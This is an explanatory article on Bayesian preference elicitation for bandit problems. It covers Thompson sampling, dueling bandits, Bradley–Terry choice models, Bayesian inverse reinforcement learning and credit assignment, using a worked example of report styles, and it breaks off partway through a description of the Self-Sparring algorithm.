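# Bayesian preference elicitation by posterior sampling: choosing what to ask people about their preferences in bandit problems

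## What problem does Bayesian preference elicitation solve?

Bayesian preference elicitation is a way of finding out what a person values by asking a limited number of questions. A program (the learner) holds a probability distribution over what the person might value and revises it after every answer. The learner uses this distribution to choose the next question and, once the questions stop, to decide what to do for the person. The idea comes from statistics and decision theory, and its applications include medical decision aids, search engines and, more recently, language models.

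An assistant can write reports in three styles: A, a one-page summary; B, a full narrative; and C, tables with notes. The user values one of them most, but the assistant has no record of which. With three styles it could ask, but that stops working when there are very many options, or when people cannot put a value on something until they see it next to something else. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes both difficulties in prenatal testing, where the right choice of test depends on how a patient values more than 70 possible outcomes. People find such questions hard, many give inconsistent answers even after training, and everyone tires eventually. The learner can therefore ask only a few questions, and it matters which ones it picks.

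### Rewards, policies and bandits

A *reward function* gives each option a number for how much the user values it. If $r(A)=2$ and $r(B)=1$, the user values style A one unit more than style B. Here $r$ is unknown. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it picks one style. With contexts, it maps each context to an option, such as A for board papers and C for budgets.

In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and finds out only about those it tries or asks about. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that the name comes from the image of a gambler at a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") that has several arms, who doesn't know what each arm pays. She can keep pulling the arm that has paid well so far (exploitation) or try arms she knows little about (exploration), and every bandit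 method is some compromise between the two.

The gambler sees her payout, but a report produces no reward that a program can measure. Yue, Broder and colleagues defined the *dueling bandit* for such cases in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. In each round, the learner picks two options (possibly the same one twice) and sees only which wins a noisy comparison. A *query* is a question of this kind put to a person. When a task takes several steps, the person may instead compare two *trajectories*. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy for one episode.

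### The running example

Suppose that experience with earlier users leaves three candidates for this user's reward function. Over the styles (A, B, C) they are (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This distribution, fixed before any answers come in, is the *prior*. The distribution after some answers is the *posterior*. A prior need not be guesswork: Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating it from the databases of patients' utility functions that medical centres already collect. ("Utility" is the decision theorist's word for what this literature otherwise calls reward.)

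Style A is best under the first function, B under the second and C under the third. So before we ask any questions, A is best with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. A's average reward is $0.5\times2+0.3\times0+0.2\times1=1.2$, B's is 1.1 and C's is 0.7. B's average is close to A's, although B is much less likely to be the best, because B is a fairly good second choice under the most probable function.

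Answers move the distribution by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r\mid \text{answer})=\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'}P(\text{answer}\mid r')\,P(r')}$$

In words, multiply each candidate's probability by how well it predicted the answer, then rescale so that the results sum to one. That requires a model of how people answer. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

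$$P(a\succ b\mid r)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Equal rewards give a coin toss, a lead of one unit gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. For the three candidates the formula predicts:

| Reward function (A, B, C) | Prior | Best style | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | A | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
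| (0, 2, 1) | 0.3 | B | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.2 | C | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Each column distinguishes one function from the other two. If the user prefers A to B, the second function loses most of its weight, while the first and third keep their ratio of five to two. More questions about A and B can't separate the first function from the third, so the learner has to ask about something else.

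The Bradley–Terry model is much older than its use here. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Luce's 1959 work on choice gave it a foundation in psychology. A close alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and the two usually fit data about equally well.

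The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding ten to every style's reward changes no prediction, and comparisons can never show whether the user likes all three styles or dislikes them all. The formula also makes odds multiply along a chain. Under the first function, the odds of A over B are $e\approx2.7$ and so are the odds of B over C, so the odds of A over C must be $e^2\approx7.4$. The formula therefore can't describe a person who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that pairwise preferences may contain such cycles, in which case "best option" needs a new definition.

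### Why ask for comparisons?

In theory, scores should be much more informative than comparisons. In the example, each style has a different reward under each candidate function, so one accurate score is enough to identify the right function. For instance, only the third function gives style A a reward of 1. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, and a noisy comparison provides less.

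This argument only works if the user and the learner use the same scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) gives the standard complaint from perception research that people need careful training before they can place things on a scale, and even then the scale varies between people and from day to day for the same person. Comparisons don't require a shared scale. Yue and colleagues make a similar point about the taste of food and the quality of search results, where most people can say which of two is better even though nobody can say what a 7 is.

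Two studies found that people judge more consistently when they compare items than when they assess each one separately. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers judging students' short answers were right 73% of the time when they sorted answers into categories and 86% when they compared the same answers with one another. Agreement between workers rose from 0.66 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports a similar gain for people judging how human-like computer-generated gestures looked. Reliability was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, and participants finished each page about six seconds sooner when comparing. But the two methods' results correlated at only about 0.45. Higher reliability means that people agree with each other more, but it doesn't show which method better captured what they value.

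There are also good reasons to ask for scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be easier to give, and that a comparison can be wasted on two options that both turn out to be bad. Comparisons work best once the learner has a shortlist and needs to order it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that putting two responses side by side can magnify unimportant differences in tone or style. The judges in that study were language models, so the result only suggests that the same might happen with people. The evidence favours comparisons for fine distinctions between good candidates, but does not support using them for everything.

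### Two kinds of regret

How well a learner is doing depends on which mistakes count. Write $a^*$ for the person's best option, $a_t$ for the option that the learner chooses in round $t$, and $\hat a_T$ for its recommendation after $T$ rounds. *Cumulative regret* is the total value lost during learning, compared with always choosing the best option:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r(a^*)-r(a_t)\bigr]$$

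*Simple regret* is the value lost by the final recommendation alone, ignoring what the learner tried on the way:

$$S_T=r(a^*)-r(\hat a_T)$$

When each round shows a pair, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the first formula with the average shortfall of the two options, $r(a^*)-\tfrac12[r(a_t)+r(a_t')]$. If the first function is the true one, the shortfall is 0.5 for showing A beside B and 1.5 for showing B beside C. Showing A beside A has no shortfall but gives the learner no information, so a learner in this setting stops exploring by showing the same option twice.

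Other papers define regret differently. Yue and colleagues measure it in probabilities of winning, so the pair A and B has a "strong" regret of 0.23. Their "weak" regret counts only the better of the two options, so it is zero here. Weak regret seems fairer if the user can take the better report and discard the other. Regret figures from different papers are therefore often in different units.

The two kinds of regret suit different jobs. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with the testing of a face cream. Every wrong treatment in the trial matters because it is given to a patient who needs a cure. The cream is tested before it is sold, and only the quality of the final product matters. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. Cumulative regret is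 the right measure for an assistant already in use, because each answer goes to someone who needed it. They observe that systems such as ChatGPT do sometimes ask users to choose between two answers, while keeping both answers good. Paid labelling is more like testing the cream, since annotators are paid even when the responses are bad, and the developer cares about the final model's behaviour and the number of labels used.

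*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) argues that a learner with a separate exploration phase can accept high regret during that phase and reach a near-optimal policy from fewer samples. It can also choose which contexts to ask about, which for a language model would mean choosing the prompts as well as the responses. Letting a learner choose its own contexts would be nearly meaningless if it were judged on cumulative regret, since it might just stay with the easy ones.

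One might still hope that a method with low cumulative regret would have low simple regret too. Up to a point it does: recommending each option in proportion to how often the learner chose it gives an expected simple regret of exactly $R_T/T$ on average. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two aims pull apart in the long run. If a strategy guarantees that expected cumulative regret grows no faster than some function $\varepsilon(n)$ of the number of rounds $n$, then for some ordering of the options its expected simple regret is at least

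$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the problem. (The theorem covers three or more options, each of which pays 0 or 1 at random.) Good bandit algorithms achieve $\varepsilon(n)=\ln n$. Their simple regret can then fall no faster than a power of $n$, whereas that of trying every option equally often falls exponentially. The reason is that a careful learner hardly touches the options that look bad, so it collects little evidence that they really are bad.

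This result applies to large $n$. The same paper shows, in theory and in simulations, that the careful strategies can still give a better final recommendation when the number of rounds is small or moderate. One person will answer perhaps a few dozen questions, so the asymptotic ranking may well be wrong for eliciting a single user's preferences. It is more relevant to a labelling project with many thousands of comparisons.

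When the reward function is uncertain, researchers often average cumulative regret over the prior. This average is called *Bayesian regret*, and Russo and Van Roy (2013) use it in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. In the running example, the best style is always worth 2 and A is worth 1.2 on average, so choosing A in the first round has an expected regret of $2-1.2=0.8$.

### Thompson sampling with one draw

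The simplest method here is *posterior sampling*, or *Thompson sampling*: draw one hypothesis from the posterior and act as if it were true. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, puts it as "Sample a plausible world from your beliefs, then act optimally within it." Suppose for now that the assistant delivers one report at a time and gets a noisy reading of its reward. In each round it

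1. draws one of the three reward functions at random, with the posterior probabilities (at the start 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2);
2. writes the report in the style that is best under that function;
3. takes the reading and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

In the first round it therefore chooses A half the time, B three times in ten and C twice in ten, which are exactly the probabilities that each style is best. Russo and Van Roy define the algorithm, also called probability matching, as choosing each option with the probability that it is best. As the posterior settles on one function, the draws stop varying and exploration fades without anyone setting a rate for it.

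A greedy learner would choose A every time, for its average of 1.2. Thompson sampling averages $0.5\times1.2+0.3\times1.1+0.2\times0.7=1.07$ in the first round, so it gives up 0.13 to try a variety of styles. The three-style example is too small to show why that loss can be worthwhile, since a few readings of any one style would identify the reward function anyway. But in many problems, trying an option gives information only about that option. Russo and colleagues describe a learner that has tried two options about a thousand times each, with success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, and has hardly tried a third, whose estimated rate is also 0.4. The greedy rule keeps picking the first option more or less indefinitely. A rule that explores at random wastes half its experiments on the second option, which has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks the three options with probabilities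 of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

This approach must be modified if the user gives only comparisons, because a comparison needs two options. The usual solution is to draw twice from the posterior and ask the user to compare the best option under each draw.

### Two lines of descent

Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Researchers then mostly ignored it for decades, though Russo and colleagues say it was independently rediscovered several times. Interest returned after two influential papers showed that it performed well in practice, and by 2017 Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix were among the companies using it.

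The other line of work starts from decision analysis, where an adviser needs the client's utilities before recommending anything. The classical tool was the *standard gamble*, in which an interviewer asks a patient whether they would take a pill that cures their condition with probability $p$ and otherwise kills them painlessly. The interviewer varies $p$ until the answer changes, then repeats this for the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues write that because this takes so long, clinicians often used one "universal" utility function for all patients, and so recommended prenatal testing to every woman over 35.

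They instead treated the patient's utilities as random variables with a prior. The program finds the best strategy under the current distribution and stops if the expected loss from recommending it is small enough. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest *value of information*, the one whose answer is expected to improve the decision most, and updates the distribution. Successive questions can be about different outcomes, so patients don't have to complete the whole search for one indifference point.

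Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, kept the distribution over utility functions but also allowed for wrong answers and put a penalty on each question. He found that when no single answer could change the decision, a program that looks only one question ahead assigns no value to any question, even if two answers together would change the decision. He therefore planned the whole sequence of questions, which takes far more computation.

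Both lines of work use a prior and Bayes' rule, but they differ in what counts as a question. In Thompson's trial, the doctor learns by treating patients, so mistakes count as they happen. Boutilier's program asks all its questions before making a single decision. Posterior sampling with comparisons combines Thompson's way of choosing with the kind of evidence Boutilier's program gets from interviews. The Bayesian approach also works without interviews. For example, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) applied it to learning from demonstrations, with a joint prior over reward functions and policies.

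## How does the learner form a belief about rewards and policies?

A distribution over reward functions implies a distribution over best policies. Thompson sampling draws from it: over many draws from the same posterior, each policy comes up about as often as it is likely to be optimal. If $\pi^*(r)$ is the best policy under $r$ and $D$ is the data so far,

$$P(\pi^*=\pi\mid D)=\int \mathbf 1[\pi^*(r)=\pi]\;dP(r\mid D)$$

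With only three candidate functions, the learner can add up probabilities instead of sampling. Suppose the user compares styles A and B and prefers A. Bayes' rule changes the weights of the three functions from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.668, 0.065 and 0.267. These are now the probabilities that A, B and C are best.

In a task with several steps, finding the best policy for a given reward function requires planning. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) also let the learner be unsure how its actions change the situation. Each draw therefore contains a set of transition probabilities as well as a reward function. Value iteration, a standard algorithm that here works backwards from the last step, then finds the best policy for that pair.

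A distribution over best policies holds less information than a distribution over reward functions. The functions (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both lead to "always write A", so a learner that can't tell them apart can still act correctly. But the distribution over best policies also leaves out how much better one policy is than another. Suppose a fourth style, D, is worth 1.5 under all three functions. D is never the best style, so it has probability zero, but before any questions its average reward of 1.5 is higher than A's 1.2. If the learner had to recommend a style then, it should recommend D, which it would never find by drawing reward functions and recording the best style for each. Sampling is therefore useful for exploring, but a final recommendation should maximise average reward under the posterior.

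### Three distributions over policies

"A distribution over policies" can mean at least three things in this literature. The distribution above is over which policy would be best for the user, and it is easy to confuse with a distribution over what the user actually does. Suppose the user writes the reports and the learner watches. The softmax rule, a common model of imperfect choice, makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward. A user with rewards (2, 1, 0) then picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A learner that knows this reward function for certain puts all its probability on "always A" as the optimal policy, but it should still expect the user to pick B or C about a third of the time, and copying the user would reproduce those mistakes.

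There is also a way to do without rewards. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, put a Gaussian prior directly on the parameters $\theta$ of a policy. They assume that the expert has some target policy in mind and prefers whichever of two trajectories looks more like what that policy would have produced. Write $d(\tau,\theta)$ for the expected distance between a trajectory $\tau$ and the trajectories that policy $\theta$ generates from the same starting state. The expert prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

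$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_2,\theta)-d(\tau_1,\theta)}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\sigma_r$ sets how often the expert errs on close calls. A sample from this posterior is a guess at the target policy, and the learner can run it without any planning. However, the target is also the most that the learner can hope to reach. If the expert's target is mediocre, nothing in the model would reveal it, because the model contains no measure of value apart from resemblance to the target. A learner with a reward function can in principle do better than the person it learned from, and can plan again if the environment changes.

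### Learning from what a person does

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis combine the distribution over rewards with the distribution over the person's actual behaviour. Their learner watches someone act in a known environment and records the states $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$. The task of working backwards from behaviour to the reward function behind it is *inverse reinforcement learning*. The model starts with a prior $\xi$ over reward functions, and for each reward function $r$ it adds a conditional prior $\psi(\pi\mid r)$ over the policies that a person with those rewards might follow. Together they give a joint prior, the probability that the reward function lies in a set $R$ and the policy in a set $P$:

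$$\phi(P,R)=\int_R \psi(P\mid r)\,d\xi(r)$$

This leaves open how rewards and behaviour are related. For that, the paper uses a softmax policy with an unknown *inverse temperature* $\eta$:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\eta Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta Q^*_r(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The person chooses at random when $\eta=0$ and almost never makes a mistake when $\eta$ is very large. Since $\eta$ is unknown, it also has a prior, a gamma distribution. The formula determines the policy from $r$ and $\eta$, so the learner only has to infer these two.

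How much the learner infers from a choice depends heavily on $\eta$. Suppose the user picks A once from the three styles. With $\eta=1$, the probability of the function that favours A rises from 0.5 to 0.81. With $\eta=0.1$, it rises only to 0.54, because a careless user might have picked anything. Repeated choices also help the learner estimate $\eta$. A user who keeps picking A is probably careful and probably values A. A user who picks all three equally often is probably not choosing carefully, so the posterior over rewards stays near the prior.

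The softmax formula depends only on the product of $\eta$ and $Q^*$. Doubling every reward and halving $\eta$ leaves behaviour unchanged, so only the priors can separate the rewards from $\eta$. The paper's prior keeps each expected reward between 0 and 1, which limits this ambiguity. The follow-up paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), makes the rewards of all states add up to one, partly to separate the reward function clearly from the temperature.

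The paper's Lemma 1 gives the posterior probability that the reward function lies in a set $B$:

$$P(r\in B\mid s^T,a^T)=\frac{\int_B\int\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,d\psi(\pi\mid r)\,d\xi(r)}{\int_{\mathcal R}\int\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,d\psi(\pi\mid r)\,d\xi(r)}$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of all reward functions. This is Bayes' rule with one simplification. The probability of the whole record is a product of two kinds of factor: the person's choices, $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and the environment's responses, $p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. The environment responds in the same way whatever the person wants. Its factors therefore come out of both integrals and cancel.

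The environment still matters, because $Q^*_r$ depends on the transition probabilities. The best action depends on where each action leads. The lemma also assumes that the environment is known. If the learner had to estimate it, the observed transitions would change its estimate of $Q^*_r$, and therefore what it can conclude from the person's actions.

### Drawing samples from the joint posterior

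The denominator in Lemma 1 runs over every possible reward function, and outside small examples nobody can compute it. *Metropolis–Hastings* sampling gets around this because it needs only ratios of posterior probabilities, in which the denominator cancels. The sampler in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis keeps a current guess $(r,\eta)$ with likelihood $L$ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a new reward function $\tilde r$ from $\xi$ and a new $\tilde\eta$ from the gamma prior.
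2. Solve the planning problem for $\tilde r$ to get its $Q^*$ values, and from them the softmax policy $\tilde\pi$.
3. Compute how well this policy predicts the recorded actions, $\tilde L=\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$.
4. Move to the new guess with probability $\min\{1,\tilde L/L\}$. Otherwise, record the current guess again.

Suppose again that the user has picked A once, and hold $\eta$ at 1. The likelihood is 0.67 under the function that favours A and 0.09 under the one that favours B. The sampler therefore always accepts a proposed move from the function that favours B to the one that favours A, but accepts the reverse move only about one time in seven. In the long run the chain visits each function in proportion to its posterior probability. It also supplies samples of the person's policy. Finding the optimal policy for each sampled $r$ then gives the distribution over best policies.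 The two researchers found in their experiments that 10,000 samples were enough, with the first 2,000 steps as a warm-up.

The prior doesn't appear in step 4 because the proposals are already drawn from it. The paper's pseudocode, however, divides the likelihood by the prior density. This contradicts the derivation just above the pseudocode and would cancel the prior's influence, so implementations should omit the division.

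The sampler is inefficient because it draws proposals from the prior, ignoring everything learned so far. As the record of behaviour grows, the posterior shrinks to a small region of the space, and almost every proposal falls outside it. The sampler must still solve a complete planning problem for each one. Proposing steps from the current guess only partly solves this, because, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, large steps are often rejected and small ones produce nearly identical samples. The method in that paper uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior density to propose points that are far away but still plausible.

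Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also give a *hybrid Gibbs* sampler, which treats the rewards that the person received along the way as another unknown. The sampler draws a reward function that fits its current guess at the sequence of rewards, using a Metropolis–Hastings step to decide whether to keep the function. It then draws a new sequence given the reward function, and repeats. This is convenient when the prior is *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a beta prior, for example, each 1 adds one to the first parameter and each 0 adds one to the second. The hybrid sampler also yields a posterior over the reward sequence, which could interest someone studying behaviour. However, it requires a strong assumption about how rewards are distributed, and it was less reliable than the plain sampler in the paper's tests.

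The method only estimates preferences from behaviour that the learner happens to observe, and never chooses a query. The two researchers acknowledge this, and describe estimation as a sub-problem that any method for choosing queries would have to solve.

### Other routes from behaviour to rewards

In their follow-up, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the softmax form "rather awkward and hard to justify" and reverse the order of inference. They first infer which policy the person follows, without using rewards, and then put a prior on how close to optimal that policy is. For each possible shortfall $\varepsilon$, they spread probability over the reward functions under which the policy falls less than $\varepsilon$ short of the best policy, and then average over $\varepsilon$.

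Suppose the learner has concluded that the user always writes A. This policy loses nothing under the function that favours A, 1 under the one that favours C and 2 under the one that favours B. With an exponential prior on the shortfall (rate 1) and equal initial weights on the three functions, the method gives them probabilities of about 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05. The prior on $\varepsilon$ does the job that $\eta$ did before, and is easier to think about, since "this person usually gets within one unit of the best" means more to most people than an inverse temperature. For a finite set of reward functions with values in $[0,1]$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, they prove that $K$ sampled policies give an expected error in the estimated values of at most

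$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\left(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\right)$$

With 10,000 samples and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about 0.35, on a scale where values can reach 10. The guarantee doesn't extend to infinite sets of reward functions.

Planning is the main computational obstacle in all of this, and recent work avoids it by starting from the $Q$-values. A reward function determines $Q^*$ only through a long calculation, but the reverse takes one line:

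$$r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a Gaussian distribution over $Q^*$ with a neural network and use this equation to derive the distribution over rewards. They have to approximate the maximum, because the maximum of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. Their method is the first Bayesian one of this kind to learn from raw pixels. They also criticise an earlier shortcut that kept a full distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of $Q^*$. This ties every reward function to one policy, which makes the posterior much too narrow. It also gives no distribution over best policies, which a learner needs if it chooses queries by sampling.

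### Learning from comparisons

When the person compares trajectories instead of demonstrating, the learner still uses Bayes' rule, but with a different choice model. Novoseller and colleagues describe a trajectory by a vector that counts how often it visits each state–action pair. If $r$ is now the vector of rewards for those pairs, the total reward of a trajectory with counts $x$ is $r^\top x$. A comparison depends only on the difference $x_i=x_{i2}-x_{i1}$ between the two count vectors. They code the answer as $y_i=\tfrac12$ if the person prefers the second trajectory and $-\tfrac12$ if the first.

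The easiest way to learn from such data is to pretend that $y_i$ equals $r^\top x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With a prior in which each reward is independently Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, the posterior is Gaussian too. Stacking the differences in a matrix $X$ and the answers in a vector $y$ gives its mean and covariance:

$$\mu=(X^\top X+\sigma^2\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,\qquad \Sigma=\sigma^2(X^\top X+\sigma^2\lambda I)^{-1}$$

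If $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$ and the user prefers A to B, the posterior means for A, B and C are $\tfrac16$, $-\tfrac16$ and 0. The variance of the difference between A and B falls from 2 to $\tfrac23$, but the variance of their sum stays at 2 because answers depend only on differences. The learner draws reward functions from this Gaussian posterior.

This is convenient but not quite right, because an answer is one of two labels and so its noise isn't Gaussian. A linear model can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1 unless the rewards are small. $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on $y$, so a surprising answer reduces the learner's uncertainty as much as a predictable one. Novoseller and colleagues still use a linear model in their proofs, with a covariance they widen to make the argument work. In their simulations they went back to the ordinary formula, because the widened covariance led to too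 much exploration.

### Why a logistic likelihood needs an approximation

The Bradley–Terry model treats answers as the two-way choices they are. If $y_i$ is now $+1$ or $-1$, the likelihood of the data is

$$P(D\mid r)=\prod_i\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_i\,r^\top x_i}}$$

In the running example, the learner could compute the posterior by multiplying each of the three priors by its likelihood and rescaling. With a continuous range of rewards, rescaling requires an integral. A Gaussian multiplied by logistic curves is not a standard distribution, and the integral has no closed form.

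*Laplace's approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that fits it near its peak. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) first find the most probable parameters by minimising the negative log posterior. They then expand that function to second order around its minimum, where the first-order term is zero. This makes the log density quadratic, so the approximation is a Gaussian with its mean at the peak and a covariance equal to the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). This matrix is enormous for neural networks, so they compute it for the last layer only.

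The approximation can be checked in a case with one unknown, the difference in reward $d$ between A and B. Suppose $d$ has a prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and the user prefers A once. Laplace's method gives a posterior mean of 0.67 and a variance of 1.38. The exact values, found by numerical integration, are 0.73 and 1.47. Laplace's method slightly underestimates both because the true posterior is skewed to the right, but it is accurate enough for most purposes.

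A Gaussian approximation works for the logistic posterior with a Gaussian prior because that posterior has a single peak. The posterior over policy parameters in Wilson and colleagues can have several peaks, and a Gaussian around one of them would miss the others. They drew samples by Hybrid (also called Hamiltonian) Monte Carlo. Markov chain sampling is also common with logistic models. For example, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts from a uniform prior over reward weights, updates it with a logistic likelihood and samples the result with a Markov chain. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses the Bayesian bootstrap, which perturbs the loss function at random, finds the parameters that minimise it, and treats them as a posterior sample.

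*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) gives a simple example in which errors in approximate samples make regret grow in proportion to time, which means that the learner never stops making mistakes. It also shows that a well-tuned gradient-based sampler can keep the guarantees of exact sampling.

Researchers sometimes adjust the posterior deliberately. Novoseller and colleagues multiply the Laplace covariance by a constant $\alpha$, which they tuned for performance. In two of their three simulated environments, the best value for the logistic model was 0.01, so the learner sampled from a distribution with a hundredth of the estimated variance. They tuned on simulated answers with almost no noise, which may partly explain the small value. With such a setting, the frequency of a policy among the draws is no longer the probability that it is optimal.

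### Credit assignment

A person who prefers one trajectory to another gives a single answer about many steps. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which steps were responsible for the preference. The regression formulas above provide a solution.

Suppose the assistant now writes a report in two steps, first an opening (summary or narrative) and then an attachment (table or notes). The user prefers summary-plus-table to narrative-plus-notes. With $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$ as before, the posterior mean is $+0.1$ for the summary and for the table, and $-0.1$ for the narrative and for the notes. This comparison doesn't show which step the user cared about, so the learner divides the credit equally. Next the user prefers summary-plus-notes to narrative-plus-table. Now the means are $+0.2$ for the summary, $-0.2$ for the narrative and zero for both attachments. The opening gets all the credit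 because the two preferred reports have only the summary in common.

A single comparison spreads credit across steps in proportion to the difference in visit counts. A step that both trajectories contain equally often gets none. A step that one trajectory repeats ten times gets ten times the credit of a step that appears once, which poorly describes someone who disliked a single moment near the end. Only further comparisons that vary the steps independently can correct this, and a learner that shows people nearly identical trajectories may never make those comparisons.

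Some methods therefore add assumptions about which steps are likely to matter. The mildest assumption is that similar steps have similar rewards. Novoseller and colleagues express it with a Gaussian process prior, which correlates the rewards of neighbouring states so that credit for one step spreads to similar ones. Their learner did well with every credit-assignment model they tried, and the Gaussian process versions often did best.

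*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) gives more credit to the steps that best predict what happens later in the trajectory, based on psychological evidence that people attend to only a few moments when they judge behaviour. It argues that credit matters because a reward function that assigns it wrongly can fit every recorded comparison and still fail on new trajectories. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights steps by their similarity to steps in expert demonstrations. With 200 comparisons, results got worse as the weights became more equal. Both are reasonable ways to guess which steps matter, but a step can predict the future well, or resemble an expert's, without being the one the person cared about.

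Shorter clips also help, since the credit is divided among fewer steps, but they make the choice model less accurate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study of how people judge short segments, which found that the difference in regret predicts their answers better than the difference in total reward. For example, a clip of a car driving steadily towards its exit may contain no reward yet, but people still prefer it to a clip of a car going the wrong way. A learner that adds up the rewards within each clip would wrongly infer that the steps towards the exit are themselves rewarded. The 2025 paper therefore uses full trajectories, even though this makes credit assignment harder.

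## How does posterior sampling choose the next question?

The learner has to use its posterior to choose a question. A comparison needs two options, but one draw from the posterior produces only one. Showing that option twice doesn't help, because the user picks either copy with probability 0.5 whichever reward function is true. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule therefore cancel, and the posterior doesn't change.

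The learner could compare A with a fixed reference, such as the style the office has always used. Every answer would give some information about the other option, but the user would have to keep reading the reference style even after it proved to be poor. The learner could also compare A with the second-best option from the same draw, which is B under the function (2, 1, 0). But this question compares the two best options under a single hypothesis, while the learner is unsure which hypothesis is true.

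Sometimes each new option can be compared with the previous one. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), six able-bodied volunteers each tried 30 gaits in a powered exoskeleton and compared each gait with the one before. Thirty trials gave up to 29 comparisons, whereas separate pairs would have given 15. This approach suits experiments in which trying an option takes much longer than judging it.

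Most methods draw twice from the posterior instead. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, explain that to keep cumulative regret low, a learner should end up comparing the best option with itself, but if it starts comparing an inferior option with itself too early, it might never detect the mistake. Two independent draws mostly avoid this problem because they often select different options while the posterior is spread out, and nearly always select the same one once it has concentrated on one option.

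### Self-Sparring

The simplest of the three algorithms treats winning a comparison as a reward of 1 and losing as a reward of 0, which turns the problem into an ordinary bandit problem. An earlier method called Sparring used two separate bandit learners, one for each side of the comparison. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) used a single learner to choose both sides in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* and called the method Self-Sparring.

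In the basic version, the learner keeps a count of wins $S_i$ and losses $F_i$ for each option $i$. In each round it

1. draws a score for every option from the distribution $\text{Beta}(S_i+1,F_i+1)$ and picks the option with the highest score;
2. draws a fresh set of scores and picks the highest again, to get the second option;
3. shows the user both options;
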